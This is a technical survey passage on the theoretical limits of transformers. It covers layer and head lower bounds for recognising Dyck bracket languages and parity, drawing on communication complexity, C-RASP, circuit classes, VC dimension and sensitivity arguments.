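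A decoder with L layers provably fails at this task if the product of heads, head dimension and precision is at most n^(2^(−4L)), where n is the length of the prompt. With L + 1 layers, a product that grows like a power of log n is enough. For two layers the exponent is 1/256, so ruling out a model whose product is 1,024 would take a prompt of 2^2560 tokens. The theorem therefore describes how size must grow with prompt length, but has no bearing on prompts of practical length.

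The proof replaces Alice and Bob with a line of players, one for each table, one for the starting number and one for the query. In each of L rounds, players later in the prompt question earlier ones and keep the answers. The earlier players keep nothing from the exchange, because causal masking stops later text from changing the vectors at earlier positions. Round by round, the proof finds a large collection of early tables that later players cannot tell apart. After L rounds, a correct model would have to give the same answer for every table in the collection, so the tables would need to have so many entries in common that the collection could not be large.

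This argument depends on masking. An encoder, in which every position can attend to the whole prompt, can solve the same task with a number of layers proportional to log L. For encoders, Chen and colleagues show that a lower bound of even a small power of n would imply a breakthrough on a long-standing open problem about circuits of linear threshold gates.

The theorem does not cover Dyck languages, and no similar bound for three or more layers could cover them, because three layers of logarithmic size already recognise Dyck-k if the attention scores may grow with the input length. It is still unknown whether two small layers can recognise Dyck-(k, D) with several bracket types and a nesting limit of at least three.

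*Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (Yang and colleagues, June 2025) takes a different approach, keeping the weights fixed as the strings grow. It studies the masked transformers whose layers correspond one for one to levels of nested counts in C-RASP. The paper proves that each additional layer allows these transformers to recognise more languages, and extends the result to several kinds of position encoding.

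The languages that separate the levels consist of alternating blocks. L₃, for example, contains strings such as `aabbba`, with blocks of a's, b's and a's again. The proof draws each string as a path on a grid, with a step right for every a and a step up for every b. A comparison between counts is a straight line on this grid. A large enough grid contains a rectangle that none of the lines cross. Fixing the beginning and end of the string keeps the rest of the path inside this rectangle, where the results of the innermost comparisons never change. This removes one level of counting. Enough repetitions leave only one level, which is not sensitive enough to the order of the symbols.

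Yang and colleagues predicted that k layers could handle L₍ₖ₊₂₎ but not L₍ₖ₊₃₎. In their experiments, models with the predicted number of layers reached at least 95 per cent accuracy for three to eleven blocks, and 62 per cent for twelve. With one layer fewer, accuracy was between 22 and 77 per cent. The predicted numbers of layers fit next-symbol prediction better than recognition. One layer can detect that a prefix of an L₃ string has reached its third block, because the last symbol is an a and a b has occurred. But one layer cannot even recognise L₂, because `aabb` and `abab` have the same number of each symbol and the same last symbol.

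Raising the nesting limit D does not move Dyck-(k, D) higher in this hierarchy, because its C-RASP programs never need more than three nested counts.

### When two levels of counting are not enough

*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (March 2026) proves that a restricted form of two-level C-RASP cannot express any Dyck language with a nesting limit, which seems to contradict the two-level program for Dyck-(1, D). In this restricted form, the first level can only compare the share of opening brackets so far with fixed fractions. The second level counts how often each comparison holds and compares a weighted sum of these counts with a multiple of the string's length.

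Two strings illustrate the problem for Dyck-(1, 2). Both begin with the same long run of `()`, then one ends in `(()())` and the other in `((()))`. Near the end, the share of opening brackets is so close to one half that comparing it with any other fraction gives the same result in both strings. Comparing it with one half shows only whether the nesting depth is positive, negative or zero. In both endings, the depth is positive after each of the first five brackets and zero after the last. The program therefore gives both strings the same answer, although the second nests three deep.

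The unrestricted program avoids this by using a constant, as in "the number of opening brackets minus the number of closing brackets is at most 2". The restriction matters for learning theory because earlier work showed how to calculate a string length that is sufficient for training on the restricted programs. The 2026 paper proves that no algorithm can calculate such a length for all two-level programs, so the earlier guarantee does not carry over to bounded Dyck languages.

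Rounding can also prevent a transformer from recognising these languages, however many layers it has. *Characterizing the Expressivity of Local Attention in Transformers* (2026) studies a logic with two operators for looking back, "at some earlier position" and "at the previous position". This logic can define Dyck-(1, 1) but not Dyck-(1, 2). Suppose a prefix has opened and closed an outer bracket many times, with long runs of `()` both inside and outside it. At the end of another long run, the recent symbols are the same whether or not the outer bracket is open, and every relevant pattern has occurred before, so a formula with a fixed number of operators cannot distinguish the two cases.

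*Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* reports that masked transformers that round even inside attention correspond to the weaker logic with only the first operator, so they cannot recognise Dyck-(1, 2) with any number of layers. Models that leave the sums inside attention unrounded need only two layers.

### Why Dyck-k should not need ever more layers

To show that no fixed number of layers is enough for a task, researchers usually compare transformers with circuits. Like AC⁰, the class TC⁰ consists of circuits with polynomial size and a fixed number of levels, but it also allows threshold gates, which output 1 if a weighted sum of their inputs is large enough. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* describes TC⁰ as an upper limit on softmax transformers, because TC⁰ circuits can carry out the sums and divisions in attention. Under the usual limits on size and precision, a task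 outside TC⁰ would therefore need more layers as inputs grow.

Dyck-k is in TC⁰. Threshold gates can count the nesting depth at every position at once. For each opening bracket and each later closing bracket, a small group of gates can check whether they are at the same depth with no other bracket at that depth between them, and whether their types match. There are fewer than N² such pairs, and the circuit can test them all in parallel. Deeper nesting changes the numbers the gates compare but doesn't require more layers of gates.

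Fixed-precision transformers cannot recognise some languages in TC⁰, so membership in the class does not guarantee that a transformer can recognise a language. But *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* cites a result by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal that transformers can solve every problem in a standard version of TC⁰ if the input is padded at the end with polynomially many blank tokens. With this padding, some fixed number of layers is enough to recognise Dyck-k at every length and nesting depth.

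Other languages probably do need a growing number of layers. One example is tracking the order of five objects through a long series of rearrangements. A finite automaton can do this, but TC⁰ circuits can do it only if TC⁰ equals NC¹, a class that contains it, which researchers generally consider unlikely.

### One layer with unlimited precision

The communication bound for one layer also fails if precision is unlimited, because a single number can then hold the whole string for the feed-forward network to decode. A lower bound for this case must therefore restrict that network instead of the precision.

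Kozachinskiy (2024), in *Lower bounds on transformers with infinite precision*, found a way to do this with the VC dimension, a measure of how varied a family of yes-or-no functions is. The family shatters a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them yes or no, some function in the family gives exactly those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the family shatters.

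As before, the proof splits the input between two players, and the second player contributes m + 1 numbers to each head of width m. If we treat these numbers as adjustable parameters, the layer becomes a family of functions of the first player's input. A theorem by Paul Goldberg and Mark Jerrum bounds the VC dimension of such a family in terms of the number of parameters and arithmetic operations, regardless of how many digits each parameter has.

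Kozachinskiy applied this to a table of n entries in which the model has to look up entry 1 and then the entry it points to. The first player holds entry 1, which points to one of the other n − 1 entries. The second player can fill in those entries to produce any pattern of answers, so the family shatters n − 1 inputs. So either the width or the feed-forward network must grow at least as fast as some fixed power of n. The same holds for deciding whether a list contains two numbers that add to zero.

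Equality is different because one layer of constant size can check it when precision is unlimited. To test whether a string is a palindrome, the layer can add up the differences between mirrored bits, weighted by 1, 1/10, 1/100 and so on. The sum is zero only if every difference is zero. The same method checks flat bracket strings, so the equality argument gives no bound for Dyck languages in this setting.

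The disjointness argument still works with unlimited precision. Kozachinskiy notes that the VC dimension is 1 for equality but n for disjointness of subsets of {1, …, n}. Dyck-1 can encode disjointness in a string of 4n + 2 brackets. If Alice's set contains a single element, the string is valid exactly when Bob's set lacks that element, so Bob can choose his set to produce any pattern of answers across Alice's n possible elements. If a single layer recognises Dyck-1, its width, number of heads or feed-forward network size must therefore grow at least as fast as a fixed power of N. This application to brackets is an original derivation, not a published result. The argument also covers Dyck-(k, D) with D ≥ 3, and the encoding with two bracket types extends it to Dyck-(2, 2).

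This bound does not apply to Dyck-(1, 2). A string of even length belongs to Dyck-(1, 2) exactly when the nesting depth is 1 after every odd position and 0 at the end. One head can add up the deviations from these values with weights 1, 1/10, 1/100 and so on. The sum is zero only if the string is valid, because the first nonzero deviation is always 2 or −2 and the later ones are too small after weighting to cancel it. For example, the depth in `())(` is 1 after the first position, −1 after the third and 0 at the end. The deviations are 0, −2 and 0, so the sum is −0.2 and the string is invalid. This construction is also original. With unlimited precision, one layer of constant size can therefore handle one bracket type with a nesting limit of two, but not three.

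### Parity and the number of heads

A single layer fails at parity, the task of deciding whether a string has an odd number of 1s, but neither communication nor VC dimension explains why. However the string is split, two players can solve parity by exchanging two bits, and its VC dimension is constant. Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga (2026) proved in *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* that a single layer fails, by measuring how often changing one bit changes the answer.

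The average sensitivity of a function is the number of positions at which flipping the bit would change the answer, averaged over all inputs. For parity on n bits, every flip changes the answer, so the average is n. With the last bit fixed, each coordinate of a head's output is a ratio of two linear functions of the other bits. Everything after attention is a fixed calculation on a fixed number of these ratios, so the answer depends on the signs of a fixed number of polynomials of fixed degree. A theorem of Daniel Kane then limits the average sensitivity to at most √n times a power of log n, which is less than parity's n for long strings. Majority, which one layer can compute, has an average sensitivity of order √n, so the bound is nearly the best possible.

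Parity also separates one layer from two, because two layers can compute it. But the sensitivity bound does not directly imply anything about Dyck-1, because almost all random bracket strings are invalid and stay invalid when one bracket is flipped. At length 100, the average sensitivity of Dyck-1 is only about 0.3.

Hsu (2026) showed in *Lower bounds for one-layer transformers that compute parity* that if a model computes the parity of n bits by applying a rational function of degree p to the output of h heads, then h × p must be at least n/4, however wide the vectors are. This is because the whole model is a rational function of the input bits with degree at most 2hp, and computing parity requires a degree of at least n/2. GPT 5.5, prompted by Hsu, derived a version for feed-forward networks with ReLU units. If the network has a fixed number of layers ℓ, each with at most w units, and the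 gap between the outputs for odd and even strings shrinks no faster than a power of 1/n, then h × w^ℓ must grow almost in proportion to n.

In September 2026, *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* proved that a single attention layer with k heads and no feed-forward network can compute parity on k bits but not on k + 1 bits, at any width and precision. The model adds the heads' outputs and answers according to the sign of a linear function of the total.

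A single pair of brackets shows how the proof works. Suppose the model reads an opening bracket, a closing bracket and an end token, where it gives its answer. It should accept `()` and `[]` and reject `(]` and `[)`. Let x be 0 if the opening bracket is round and 1 if it is square, and define y the same way for the closing bracket. The model must accept exactly when x and y are equal, so it has to compute the negation of their exclusive-or, and exclusive-or is parity on two bits.

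With one head, the final number is a ratio s(x, y) / d(x, y). The denominator d is positive, so only the sign of s matters. Since s is a sum of contributions from separate positions, each part of it depends on x alone, on y alone or on neither. Therefore

s(0, 0) − s(0, 1) − s(1, 0) + s(1, 1) = 0,

because every part appears equally often with a plus and a minus sign. A correct model would need s(0, 0) and s(1, 1) to be positive and the other two values to be zero or negative. The left side would then be positive, which is a contradiction.

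For k heads and k + 1 bits, the final number is a sum of k ratios. Multiplying it by all k denominators leaves its sign unchanged and turns it into a sum of products. Each product has k factors, and each factor depends on at most one bit, so every product is independent of at least one of the k + 1 bits. We then add up the results for all inputs, with a plus sign if the number of 1s is even and a minus sign if it is odd. Flipping a bit that a product does not depend on leaves the product unchanged but reverses its sign in this sum, so the terms cancel in pairs and the total is zero. If the model computed parity correctly, no signed result would be negative and at least half would be positive, so the total could not be zero.

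Two heads are enough to check whether the pair of brackets matches. Let c be the number of square brackets in the pair. The first head can contribute 1 + 15/(4(c + 1)) and the second −35/(4(c + 2)). The total is 3/8 for `()`, −1/24 for a mismatched pair and 1/16 for `[]`, so it is positive only when the brackets match.

A feed-forward network makes the second head unnecessary. One head can compute the share of square brackets, which is 0, 1/2 or 1. Two ReLU units then compute how far that share is from 1/2, and the distance is zero only for a mismatched pair. The exact head count therefore applies only to attention without a feed-forward network.

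### Parity inside a bracket string

The head bound also applies to Dyck-1, because a longer bracket string can encode parity on more bits. The following encoding is another original derivation. For P bits, the string consists of P − 1 opening brackets, then one block for each P-bit pattern with an odd number of 1s, then P − 1 closing brackets.

The first half of a block has a `)` for each bit that agrees with the block's pattern and a `(` for each bit that differs. The nesting depth starts at P − 1, falls to −1 if all the bits agree, and stays at zero or above otherwise. The second half repeats the first in reverse with every bracket flipped, which brings the depth back to P − 1. The whole string is therefore valid unless the bits match one of the odd patterns, so it is valid exactly when the number of 1s is even.

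For two bits, the blocks stand for the patterns 10 and 01:

| Bits | String | In Dyck-1? |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | `(()())()()` | yes |
| 10 | `())(((()))` | no |
| 01 | `((())))(()` | no |
| 11 | `()()(()())` | yes |

Each bracket depends on at most one bit and the last bracket is always the same, so the alternating-sum argument applies. Without a feed-forward network, one head cannot recognise Dyck-1 at length 10. In general, the string has P × 2^P + 2P − 2 brackets, and a layer needs at least P heads to classify all such strings correctly. For example, at 10,258 brackets it needs at least ten heads, whatever its width and precision. So the number of heads needed grows at least roughly like log N.

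Hsu's bound also applies here. If a rational function of degree p processes the output of h heads, recognising these strings requires h × p to be at least P/4. Both bounds grow far more slowly than the communication bound, but they hold at unlimited precision.
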